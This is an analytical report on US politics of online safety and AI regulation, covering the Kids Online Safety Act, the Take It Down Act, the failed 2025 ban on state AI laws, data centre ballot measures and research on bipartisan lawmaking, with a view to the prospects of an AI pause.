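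Both bills also have a privacy problem. Each says it does not require age checks, but Joe Mullin of EFF argues that a company responsible for what it should have known will collect more information about everyone's age, probably through identity documents or facial scans. The tougher knowledge standard, which child safety advocates regard as a victory, makes this more likely. The Center for Democracy and Technology would prefer Congress to limit the data companies collect.

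The changes House Republicans made are partly consistent with sincere concern about speech. They removed the mental health harms, which are most closely tied to lawful content, and kept threats, exploitation and drug sales, which are largely illegal already. They also left compulsive use off the list of harms, which is harder to defend on free speech grounds, although the House bill requires controls that limit addictive features. Free speech is a serious reason to rewrite the duty of care, but it doesn't fully explain why House leaders rejected it altogether.

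### Why the Take It Down Act passed

Congress did pass one law on online harm in this period. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent, and the House passed it 409 to 2.

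The Take It Down Act was much easier to support than the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) because its scope was narrower. Nearly every state already had a law against sharing real intimate images without consent, and almost nobody defends the practice. A platform's main duty starts when it receives a request to remove a particular image, so it doesn't have to predict which features will harm which children. Companies such as Meta, Google and Snap supported the bill, which didn't threaten the way they make money.

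The bill also had powerful supporters. Cruz wrote it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. Their help mattered because an earlier version had passed the Senate in December 2024 but died in the House when a spending deal that included it collapsed.

Free speech groups also objected to the Take It Down Act. EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that platforms with 48 hours to act would remove lawful images rather than investigate, and that people could file false requests to silence critics. In March 2025 Trump told Congress that he would use the law himself, saying nobody was treated worse online than he was. Yet only two House members, Republicans Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison, voted no. The free speech objection to KOSA is stronger because its duty of care covers far more lawful speech. Still, the comparison suggests that free speech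 concerns do much more to stop a bill when a major company also opposes it.

### Would any of these be a major reform?

The Take It Down Act is binding and does not expire, but it is narrow and places little burden on platforms. It gives victims a right they badly needed but does not change how social media works for most people.

The KIDS Act would do more, since it would cover most large social platforms and require yearly independent audits. But the change would be moderate, because Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat already offer some similar protections. Making these protections compulsory would still be useful, since the Congressional Research Service notes that no federal law requires them and companies could withdraw them.

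The Senate's KOSA comes closest to a major reform. The law firm Cooley, in *Comprehensive online safety legislation comes to the US* (2026), judged that it would change American regulation more than the House bill would, and reported that 40 state and territorial attorneys general preferred the Senate version. It could force companies to redesign the features that keep young people on their platforms, which would reduce a source of advertising revenue. But an FTC that disliked the law could weaken it by setting a low bar for reasonable care.

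Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January 2027, AsiaOne reported. That may help the bills, since Democratic leaders will decide what reaches the House floor. Lieu's comment suggests that at least some Democrats would want a stronger bill. But Blackburn, who ran for governor of Tennessee in 2026, was expected to leave the Senate, and Trump would still have to sign any bill that passed.

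Even the Senate bill is mild compared with an AI pause. Meta could comply and still run Instagram, recommend videos and sell advertising aimed at adults. Bereaved parents advocate for the bill, leaders of both parties co-sponsor it and some large technology companies support it, but it has not become law after almost five years in Congress.

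## Why do these coalitions block more easily than they build?

The campaigns for a surveillance warrant and for a duty of care have both come close to winning in Congress, but neither has produced a law. Similar alliances have been much better at blocking legislation, partly because Senate rules let opponents stop a bill with far fewer votes than supporters need to pass it.

### The arithmetic

In 2025 and 2026 the Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, counting the independents who sit with them. If 70 percent of the Democrats and 25 percent of the Republicans support a bill, it has 46 votes (33 Democrats and 13 Republicans) and fails, because ending a filibuster takes 60. If the majority leader instead brings up a bill that does the opposite, the same 46 senators can keep it from a final vote, because that takes only 41.

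To pass its own bill, this coalition would have to keep all 13 of its Republicans and win over every Democrat, which would give it exactly the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Even if the 2026 elections produced a Senate of 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans, the same share of each party would give the coalition 39 Democratic and 11 Republican votes, 10 short of 60.

Opponents also get more chances, since they can stop a bill by winning at any one veto point. If a bill had an 80 percent chance at each of five stages (a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, and then the president), and the results were independent, it would become law about a third of the time. The real odds are probably a bit better, because a bill popular in one chamber tends to be popular in the other.

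These coalitions also block more easily because opponents only have to agree on what they reject, as they did in the campaigns against the Common Core and the Pentagon budget. In AI Now Institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*, Amba Kak says, "It’s easy for all of us to agree on what we don’t want." Kak, who helps run the institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thinks it is harder for them to say what they do want.

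In *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, argues that people fighting a bad bill can raise any objection that might move a vote, even one they don't care much about, while people promoting a bill have to defend a particular text and the reasons for it. He was writing about a successful block, the left-right coalition's best-known victory on AI.

### The ban on state AI laws

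In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Some news reports called it an "AI pause", but it would have paused regulation, not AI development.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had suggested the idea the year before, according to Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, then proposed it for the budget bill, a package of tax and spending cuts that President Trump badly wanted. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, Guthrie quickly won over the White House and Republican leaders in both chambers but later admitted he had done too little to prepare other Republicans for it.

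In May 2025, the House passed the budget bill, which included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, by a single vote, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said afterwards that she had not known about the ban and would have voted no, which might have been enough to defeat the bill. The ban therefore passed the House partly because some members who would have opposed it had not noticed it.

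The Senate's Byrd rule was an obstacle to a plain ban on state AI laws, because such a ban has no direct effect on the federal budget. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of funding. States could get a share of a new $500 million AI infrastructure fund only if they stopped regulating AI for ten years, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that a loophole also put $42 billion of broadband grants at risk. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, decided that Cruz's version complied with the Byrd rule.

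Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft backed the ban on state AI laws, as did Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser. They argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Their concern about conflicting rules was reasonable, since AI services cross state lines and Congress can regulate interstate commerce. But Congress had not passed its own rules to replace the state laws. On the Senate floor, Marsha Blackburn pointed out that the states, unlike Congress, had acted to protect children and copyright.

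Opposition to the ban was unusually broad. Senators Elizabeth Warren, Ed Markey and Bernie Sanders and union leaders opposed it from the left, joined from the right by Senators Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump aide with a popular podcast. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from Cantwell's side, lists 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and think tanks from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress among the opponents. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, 260 state legislators, half of them Republicans, also urged Congress in a letter to drop the ban.

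State officials had a direct stake because the ban would have covered laws they had already passed. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that it would have undone new protections for children and that her legislature could not have responded for two years. Greene objected to taking power away from the states, and Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's musicians from AI imitations. Conservatives who believed that social media companies had silenced them did not want to help technology companies.

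Fear of an AI catastrophe was a side argument in the public debate, and most of the ban's opponents would have opposed it anyway. Mowshowitz thinks this fear had almost no part, apart from some remarks by the podcaster Joe Rogan, but that slightly understates it. Greene said she would not vote for "the development of Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, and a group called the Alliance for Secure AI prepared advertisements about AI "going rogue" for conservative audiences.

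### The deal that failed

A budget bill can't be filibustered, so the coalition couldn't block it with 41 votes. To amend the bill, it needed 51 votes, because a tied vote defeats an amendment. That meant all 47 Democrats and at least four Republicans. The Texas Tribune named Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Johnson as the most ardent Republican opponents. If Blackburn changed sides, the coalition would need another Republican.

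On Sunday, June 29, 2025, Blackburn changed sides, agreeing with Cruz on a five-year ban that would exempt state laws on subjects such as child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's likeness without consent. She agreed partly because she hoped Cruz would then help advance the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

That night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis arguing that the new text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Mowshowitz notes that the text would have let companies challenge obligations they considered too burdensome. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders, while Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. On Monday night Blackburn withdrew from the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban entirely.

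Even then the result was uncertain. A reporter quoted by Mowshowitz counted three likely Republican votes against the ban, one too few, and Davis replied that there were more. Mark Beall, a lobbyist for AI safeguards, told Woolf that at about one in the morning everyone "sort of realised that the votes weren’t there". The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

### How much of the 99 was real?

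The 99 senators who voted to remove the ban included some who still wanted it, such as Cruz. He had suggested a voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded one, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against removal, and Mowshowitz says he was opposing every amendment on principle.

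Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst at the free-market Abundance Institute, thinks Republican leaders arranged the near-unanimous vote to reunite their senators before the final vote on the budget bill. He thinks opponents of the ban had won a "really close" fight. Supporters of the ban had an interest in describing it that way, but the head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group on the winning side, also said that only hours earlier the ban had looked like it might survive (quoted in Brown and O'Brien, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

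A rough count supports Chilson. Susan Collins of Maine co-sponsored the amendment, bringing the number of Republicans who had openly opposed the ban to five. With all 47 Democrats, that is 52 votes. The other 47 came from Republicans who may have been persuaded or may have preferred not to be on the losing side. Fifty-two votes are enough to strike a clause from a budget bill, but they are eight short of the 60 those senators would need to pass their own AI law.

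Trump's silence also helped. Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz pressed him to back the ban, but Davis texted him advising him to stay neutral, and Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) reported that Trump never said anything specific about it. Republican senators could therefore vote against the ban without defying their president. The coalition needed only Trump's neutrality, whereas the First Step Act needed his active support to pass.

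Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, argues that the result was more a victory for critics of the technology industry than for AI safety, and that a ban limited to state laws on extreme risks would probably have passed. Nobody can test that, but Blackburn's behaviour makes it plausible, because the coalition might have lost without her. She accepted a ban on most state AI laws when she thought children and musicians would stay protected, and she left the deal when she learned that they might not.

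Blocking one bill can also alienate people whose support a coalition may need to pass the next. An AI lobbyist told Axios that by walking away from Cruz, Blackburn had frozen whatever momentum KOSA still had. The damage was temporary, since Cruz's committee approved KOSA unanimously 13 months later.

### Has the block held?

Guthrie immediately promised to keep trying. In November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to override state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). This time, they and the White House hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. UnHerd (2025) described an opposing alliance that included California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, and the Republican governors Ron DeSantis and Sarah Huckabee Sanders.

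The 47 Democrats had enough votes to block the defence bill with a filibuster, without Republican help. But few senators want to hold up military spending over one clause, so Republican dissent probably did more to persuade party leaders that the clause wasn't worth the trouble, and Congress left it out.

Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, much as Cruz had tried to do. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement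 that federal rules may already override some state AI laws.

None of these is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to cancel state laws. No court had ruled on the dispute by late November 2026, but the pressure may still be having an effect. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law that mainly requires companies to give notice when they use AI. EPIC said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Colorado had amended the law before.

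In Congress, the proposals have become narrower and gained Democratic support. In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It would not affect state laws that protect minors or rules for businesses that use AI.

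This is close to the narrow ban that Transformer expected to succeed, though it would come with federal rules. It spares the laws that brought governors and child safety groups into the 2025 fight, but overrides the kind that people worried about advanced AI want most. On November 19, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let a state law stand if it was more protective than the federal one. That would remove much of the objection, although somebody would have to decide which laws count as more protective.

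The block has therefore held in law for 17 months. But its opponents can keep proposing versions that fewer people object to, and its supporters have to defeat each one. A president can also act by executive order, which 41 senators can't filibuster.

### Data centres on the ballot

Left-right opposition has had more success below the federal level, against data centres, the warehouses of computers that companies use to train and run AI. Levy (2026) reports in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* that by August 2026 this opposition had disrupted the plans of some of the world's richest companies and prompted Trump to defend the industry.

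Many of these fights end in a local vote. In April 2026, 66 percent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, supported a measure that Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) called the first of its kind. It required the city to get voters' approval for certain tax-financed development districts worth more than $10 million. Data centre projects are among those that use such districts, but the measure did not ban data centres. By August 11, voters had decided four local measures on data centres and had chosen tighter limits each time (Ballotpedia, 2026).

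The largest test came on November 3, 2026. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict data centre construction in different ways, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77 percent of all those voting opposed data centre development and that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

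In Ohio, the bipartisan group Conserve Ohio supported charter proposals to restrict very large data centres in ten cities and villages. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that all ten passed, several with more than 70 percent of the vote. Groups linked to Leading the Future, the AI industry's political fund, had spent millions on races around the country with little success.

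These results overstate national opposition, because people are most likely to force a vote where a project has already angered them. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. A September 2025 poll cited by Fortune (2025) found that 44 percent of Americans would welcome a data centre nearby, so the country as a whole was much more evenly divided. Still, it is hard to think of another AI policy that voters in so many places have agreed on.

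Local votes suit a left-right coalition well. Once a measure is on the ballot, a simple majority decides it, and no committee chair or Speaker can prevent the vote. Neighbours who worry about electricity bills can vote with others who worry about water, air pollution or the loss of farmland, even if none of them has an opinion about superintelligence.

The status quo also favours opponents of data centres. A data centre often needs rezoning, a tax break or some other local approval, so opponents can stop a project by getting a town to refuse. People who want to stop the training of more powerful models have no comparable approval to block.

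### Slowing AI or moving it

Whether the votes slow AI development depends on what companies do after losing one. A local ban applies only inside the municipality that passed it, and a developer can often go to the next county or another state. Where a model is trained matters little to users, because a company can train it in North Dakota and offer it everywhere.

Each refusal can still delay a developer by months and push it towards a more expensive site, because a large data centre needs land and an enormous supply of electricity, and only a limited number of places can provide both soon. Even the prospect of a vote can discourage building. MultiState, a firm that tracks state and local policy, reported this effect in Monterey Park, California, before residents had voted on a ban. In *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026), the firm said the consequences for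 AI capacity "could be substantial" if such measures succeeded.

So far the votes have probably relocated more construction than they have prevented, because forty towns are a tiny share of the places where a company could build. Counting defeated projects isn't enough to check this, since the count doesn't show which ones developers built elsewhere.

Statewide bans would be harder to avoid. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine, Keisha Lance Bottoms and Hannah Pingree, have both called for a pause in data centre construction, and Georgia is one of the industry's main centres of growth. If several such states acted together, companies would begin to run short of good sites. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill for a national moratorium, which would leave companies only sites abroad, but the same threshold that makes blocking easy would let 41 senators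 stop it.

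## Do major US laws pass with one party's votes or with both?

Because 41 senators can block most bills, Congress rarely passes a law on one party's votes alone. Over the past 50 years, the average law passed with 78 percent of House members and 77 senators in favour, according to *Congress as Problem Solver* (Curry and Lee 2026). In their book *The Limits of Party* (2020), the political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee challenged the common belief that stronger parties have made lawmaking more partisan.

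These averages describe only bills that became law. They show that a law usually needs votes from both parties, which is encouraging for a left-right coalition, but they don't show that a bill with such votes is likely to become law. Across all recorded votes in Congress in 2025, a majority of one party opposed a majority of the other 85.3 percent of the time, according to Roll Call's *Vote studies 2025 sets new mark for partisanship on Capitol Hill* (2026). The previous record was 74.6 percent, in 2023. Both sets of figures can be true because many recorded votes concern amendments, procedure, nominations or bills that never become law.

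### What scholars count as major

Minor laws that nobody opposes could be pushing the averages up, so Curry and Lee looked separately at landmark laws listed by David Mayhew, a Yale political scientist. Mayhew compiles a list at the end of each Congress, relying heavily on what journalists judged important at the time. The average law on these lists still passed the House with 70 percent support and the Senate with 77 percent.

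In *Non-Party Government*, Curry and Lee also measured minority-party support for landmark laws from 1973 to 2016. On average, 66 percent of the House minority voted for a landmark law. Most of the House minority opposed about a third of these laws, and most of the Senate minority opposed about a fifth.

An important law may place no real burden on an organised interest, in which case it isn't a major reform in the sense used here. The recent "major enactments" that Curry and Lee credit to cross-party negotiation include one law that stabilised the Postal Service's finances, another that expanded protected wilderness, and several that mainly spend money. The record on landmark laws therefore probably overstates how often the two parties join to restrict a powerful industry.

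### What a party gets from its own agenda

Curry and Lee also examined what happens to causes that do have a party home. They identified 312 majority-party priorities between 1985 and 2024, using majority leaders' opening speeches in each Congress and the low bill numbers, such as H.R. 1, that leaders reserve for their priorities. Congress passed a law on 152 of them, or 49 percent, so even a cause at the top of a majority party's agenda fails about half the time.

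On 54 percent of the priorities that became law, the majority started with a partisan proposal and backed down on its most contentious parts. On 33 percent it sought broad support from the start, and on 8 percent it traded its own priorities for some of the minority's. It pushed a law through without significant concessions on only 14 percent. (The figures add up to more than 100 because some laws fitted two descriptions.)

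Complete victories are even rarer. Curry and Lee found 10 among 254 priorities between 1985 and 2016, or 4 percent. In each, the majority party got most of what it wanted while most of the other party voted no in both chambers and none of that other party's top leaders endorsed the law. Nine of the 10 came when one party held both chambers and the White House.

That kind of control improves a party's chances of a clear win but doesn't greatly reduce its failures, as the results for 1985 to 2020 in Curry and Lee (2022), in *One Obstacle among Many*, make clear:

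| What the majority party got on a priority | One party held Congress and the White House | Divided government |
|---|---|---|
| Most of what it wanted | 35% | 15% |
| Some of what it wanted | 22% | 34% |
| No law | 43% | 51% |

If a Democratic majority in Congress made an AI pause a priority under a Republican president, the party would have about a one in seven chance of getting most of what it wanted, assuming the pause did as well as the average priority in divided government. The real chance would be lower, because that average includes much easier subjects, such as farm and highway bills.

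The filibuster explains only a third of the failures under one-party control. The rest happened because members of the majority party could not agree among themselves. In 2009 House Democrats held 256 seats but could not find the 218 votes for their climate bill without Republican help. Senate Democrats held 59 or 60 seats, but disagreements among them kept the bill from even reaching a vote to end debate. A party home would therefore not guarantee that an AI pause passes, particularly if many Democrats adopted the pause reluctantly.

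Still, a place on the agenda helps a lot. The 312 priorities don't include causes that neither party has adopted, so Curry and Lee's figures give no success rate for left-right coalitions. It is hard to see why such causes would succeed more often than majority parties do with their leaders' backing, which is 49 percent of the time.

The few one-party laws also impose some of the heaviest recent burdens on organised interests. Curry and Lee list seven one-party victories since 2009, among them the Affordable Care Act, the Dodd–Frank law on banks and the Inflation Reduction Act, which raised taxes on the wealthiest businesses. This gives some support to Dagan and Teles's advice that causes needing regulation or taxes should rely on a single party.

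The drawback of a one-party law is that the other party may undo it. The Inflation Reduction Act created clean energy tax credits in 2022, and in 2025 Republicans began to dismantle many of them with a one-party law of their own. The Affordable Care Act, however, survived a determined Republican attempt to repeal it in 2017. An AI pause imposed by one party would remain at risk of repeal, and a single lapse might be enough for companies to train the systems it was meant to prevent.

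### Do cosponsors from the other party help?

A left-right coalition can usually offer a sponsor a list of cosponsors from both sides, which party bills often lack. In *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking*, Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman (2022) examined how much this helps, using all public bills introduced between 1973 and 2016. For each legislator in each Congress, they calculated the average share of cosponsors who came from the other party. They compared this with a score for how far the legislator's bills advanced, where the average score is 1.

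Legislators scored higher when more of their cosponsors came from the other party. A 19-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with a score about 0.08 higher in the House and 0.06 higher in the Senate, or 6 to 8 percent of the average. The pattern held when the researchers compared the same person's record in different Congresses, so it doesn't simply reflect some members being better legislators overall. It did not weaken as the parties moved apart. Scores were highest when about half the cosponsors came from each party.

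Harbridge-Yong and her colleagues think committee chairs take such support as a sign that a bill is worth their limited time. But House committee chairs all come from the majority party, and in their results, chairing a committee was associated with a score 2.8 points higher, more than 30 times the gain from those extra cosponsors.

The study measures legislators rather than the odds that a particular bill will pass, and it can't fully separate the effect of broad support from that of mild content. Harbridge-Yong and colleagues acknowledge that sponsors who work across party lines often remove what the other side finds most onerous. For a pause, that would probably mean removing the limit on what companies may train. Even when a bill's text stays strong, cosponsors don't guarantee that it becomes law. The Kids Online Safety Act has had about 75 cosponsors in the Senate but has not been enacted.

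### Leaders, the centre and the wings

Most laws that pass with both parties' votes do not seem to come from left-right coalitions. Eighty-three percent of the majority party's priorities that became law were endorsed by at least one top leader of the minority party. Leaders or centrists were also in charge of the negotiations that Curry and Lee describe in detail.

The CARES Act, the main pandemic relief law of March 2020, began as a $1 trillion proposal from Mitch McConnell, then the Senate's Republican leader. Democrats called it inadequate and asked for larger unemployment payments and more money for hospitals and states. Leaders settled the dispute by including both parties' priorities, and the cost rose to $2.2 trillion. In December 2020, each party instead dropped a demand to pass a $900 billion package. Democrats gave up new aid to state governments, and Republicans gave up protection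 for businesses against pandemic lawsuits.

Centrist senators wrote the 2022 law on counting electoral votes, which Congress passed in response to Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election. Joe Manchin, a conservative Democrat, and Susan Collins, a moderate Republican, led a group of 16 senators who limited the bill to fixing weaknesses in the old counting law. House Democrats passed a broader version with only 10 Republican votes, but the final law stayed close to the senators' text.

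A left-right coalition would find either method difficult. Its members don't control the spending bills or the floor schedule, so they have little to trade. They can narrow a pause bill, but not very far, because it must still require companies to stop building more powerful systems.

The roles of the centre and the wings are sometimes hard to separate. The Lugar Center's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Are More Effective* notes that firm liberals and conservatives also cosponsor bills across party lines, and the First Step Act needed party leaders as well as activists from both wings. Curry and Lee classify laws by how the majority party won votes, not by where support began. The claim that leaders and centrists build most cross-party laws therefore rests on leaders' endorsements and well-documented cases, not on an exact count.

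### When the wings vote together

Political scientists use the term "ends against the middle" for votes in which the left and right oppose everyone in between. These votes distort the usual measures of ideology, which assume that support for a bill rises or falls steadily from left to right. One widely used method ranked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat, among the more conservative House Democrats because she often voted no alongside Republicans.

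*Ends Against the Middle*, by Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, presents a model in which support can peak at some point on the left-right scale and fall on both sides of it. Nearly 17 percent of recorded House votes in 2019 and 2020 followed this pattern. In the Congresses from 2007 to 2020, counting both chambers, the share ranged from about one in ten to one in three.

That is a surprisingly large share, but it doesn't mean that left-right coalitions are common. In one of their examples, the House voted in early 2019 on a bill to avert a government shutdown. The bill's opponents wanted opposite changes: Republicans objected that it had no money for a border wall, and left-wing Democrats objected that it did not cut spending on migrant detention enough. Most Republicans opposed the bill, not just the party's right wing.

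The model is designed to fit this kind of joint opposition, because it gives the middle the highest probability of voting yes. A vote like the one on the 2013 Amash–Conyers amendment, when both wings wanted the same limit on surveillance, would not fit it well. The 17 percent is therefore good evidence of how often the two ends reject a bill, but very weak evidence of how often they try to pass one.

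Even these joint rejections seldom change the result. In *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, Fowler and Lewis (2026) argue that many of the no votes are protests by majority-party members who prefer the bill to existing law. They looked for such protests in House votes between 1889 and 2022 in which at least 90 percent of the majority party voted yes. Protests make up roughly 1 to 3 percent of votes and rarely decide a bill's fate, according to the University of Chicago's *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds*.

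A protest can matter more when the majority is slim, because a handful of members can defeat their own leaders, as House Republicans did over Section 702 surveillance in April 2026. Some members may also be content with blocking legislation. In Vanderbilt University's *Quantifying the power of bipartisan coalitions* (2023), Harbridge-Yong notes that inaction can benefit conservatives who want a smaller government. Libertarians can therefore reliably help defeat a bill but have little interest in passing a new regulation, even one aimed at companies they distrust.

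### The case for staying quiet

There are two competing explanations for when the parties pass legislation together. Slow Boring's mid-2021 newsletter article *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress* offers one, arguing that Congress acts across party lines because the public isn't paying attention.

The reasoning is that if voters notice a popular new law, the president gets some of the credit, so members of the other party have a reason to oppose it even if they like its contents. Their own primary voters may also punish them for helping the president. On an obscure subject, nobody sees the law as a win for either party, so members can vote for what they think is sensible.

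The article's examples include a 2015 rewrite of federal schools policy, a 2020 crackdown on anonymous shell companies, and a 2020 law that reduced the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. The hydrofluorocarbon law is an interesting precedent for AI because it restricted what an industry could do. It passed as part of an energy bill that few people thought of as climate legislation.

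Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, still defended the idea of a secret Congress in *The Best-Kept Secret in Washington* (Kosar and Guida, 2026). But the idea's supporters may have cause and effect partly reversed. Journalists report on conflict, so a bill that both parties already like attracts little attention. Keeping a divisive bill out of the news would not necessarily make the parties agree on it.

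If the account is right, a campaign for an AI pause is using a poor strategy. Slow Boring advises advocates to educate congressional staff and help interested members write bills, rather than launch a hashtag campaign or a mass movement. That advice might work for modest AI measures, such as funding for safety research. It would be much harder to follow for a pause, because the companies that stood to lose from it would publicize it.

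### Laws after a crisis

The other account holds that a crisis can push the parties into acting on a subject that everyone is watching. Three laws from 2021 and 2022 are useful tests:

| Law | What came before it | Senate vote | House vote | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, 2021 | Years of overdue repairs, then the pandemic | 69–30 | 228–206 | 19 senators, 13 House members |
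| Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, 2022 | Mass shootings in Buffalo and in Uvalde, Texas | 65–33 | 234–193 | 15 senators, 14 House members |
| CHIPS and Science Act, 2022 | A shortage of computer chips and rivalry with China | 64–33 | 243–187 | 17 senators, 24 House members |

The gun law fits the crisis account best. Slow Boring had listed gun control among the issues deadlocked in Congress, and a year later the Senate passed a gun law within a month of the Uvalde shooting. But a crisis isn't always enough. A bill to expand background checks failed in the Senate in 2013, months after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School.

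The semiconductor law partly fits both accounts. A 2021 Senate bill that led to it drew 68 votes with little public attention, while the chip shortage gave Congress a reason to hurry. The infrastructure law fits neither very well, because no single emergency prompted it and the press followed the negotiations closely. Daniel Stid, who writes about American democracy, nevertheless credits the secret Congress with both laws, but the theory becomes rather loose if it covers such a well-publicised law. Curry and Lee cite both laws as examples of ordinary negotiation.

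Each of the three laws passed with votes from nearly every Democrat and a minority of Senate Republicans, including McConnell. None was passed by a left-right coalition. On the left, six House Democrats voted against the infrastructure law, and Bernie Sanders voted against the semiconductor law because he objected to subsidising profitable companies.

The laws also burdened very different groups than an AI pause would. Infrastructure spending pleased builders and local governments, and the semiconductor law gave manufacturers money. Only the gun law faced a determined lobby, and that law was modest. It tightened background checks for buyers under 21 but left out the assault weapons ban and universal background checks that many Democrats wanted.

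The crisis account is more hopeful for an AI pause than the case for staying quiet, because it implies that a loud demand can succeed. It also implies that success depends on an event that supporters can't control and are trying to prevent. A serious but limited AI accident might bring enough votes for a law, and having a bill already drafted would help. But legislators in a hurry tend to pass whatever already has wide agreement, and after an accident that could easily be reporting rules or safety tests instead of a pause.

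### When a president takes a side

A president's involvement can change the votes on a bill even if its text stays the same. Lee found that when presidents champion an issue, the parties in Congress move further apart on it. Members of the president's party benefit when the president succeeds, while the opposing party gains little and may be hurt.

The First Step Act is an apparent exception. Trump's endorsement helped it pass by wide margins because the votes it lacked were Republican. Democrats had wanted sentencing reform for years and could hardly abandon it because Trump agreed. A president's public support is therefore most useful when the other party is already committed, and most harmful when its members are undecided.

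Similar reasoning applies to public opposition. Trump's White House favours light federal rules for AI, so Republicans who backed a pause would risk a fight with their own president. A future Democratic president could remove the threat of a veto, but making a pause a signature cause might drive away the Republican senators needed to reach 60 votes.

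## Who is in the left-right coalition on AI, and what do its members agree on?

The left-right coalition on AI includes populist conservatives, progressives, labour unions, religious leaders, bereaved parents, and researchers who fear that humans will lose control of advanced AI. Some helped defeat a proposed ban on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from the budget bill in July 2025. Many have since signed a call for a prohibition on superintelligence. The prohibition would resemble an AI pause but restrict companies less, and its supporters disagree about how to achieve it.

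### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised the coalition's best-known joint efforts. It had already published an open letter in 2023 asking AI laboratories to stop training their most advanced systems for at least six months. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), more than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who later founded an AI company.

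FLI released a much shorter statement on October 22, 2025. Bloomberg Government covered it that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, at least until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the idea has "strong public buy-in". The statement is a single sentence, so it leaves open who would decide whether scientists agree and how the public would consent, whether by a poll, a referendum or a vote in Congress.

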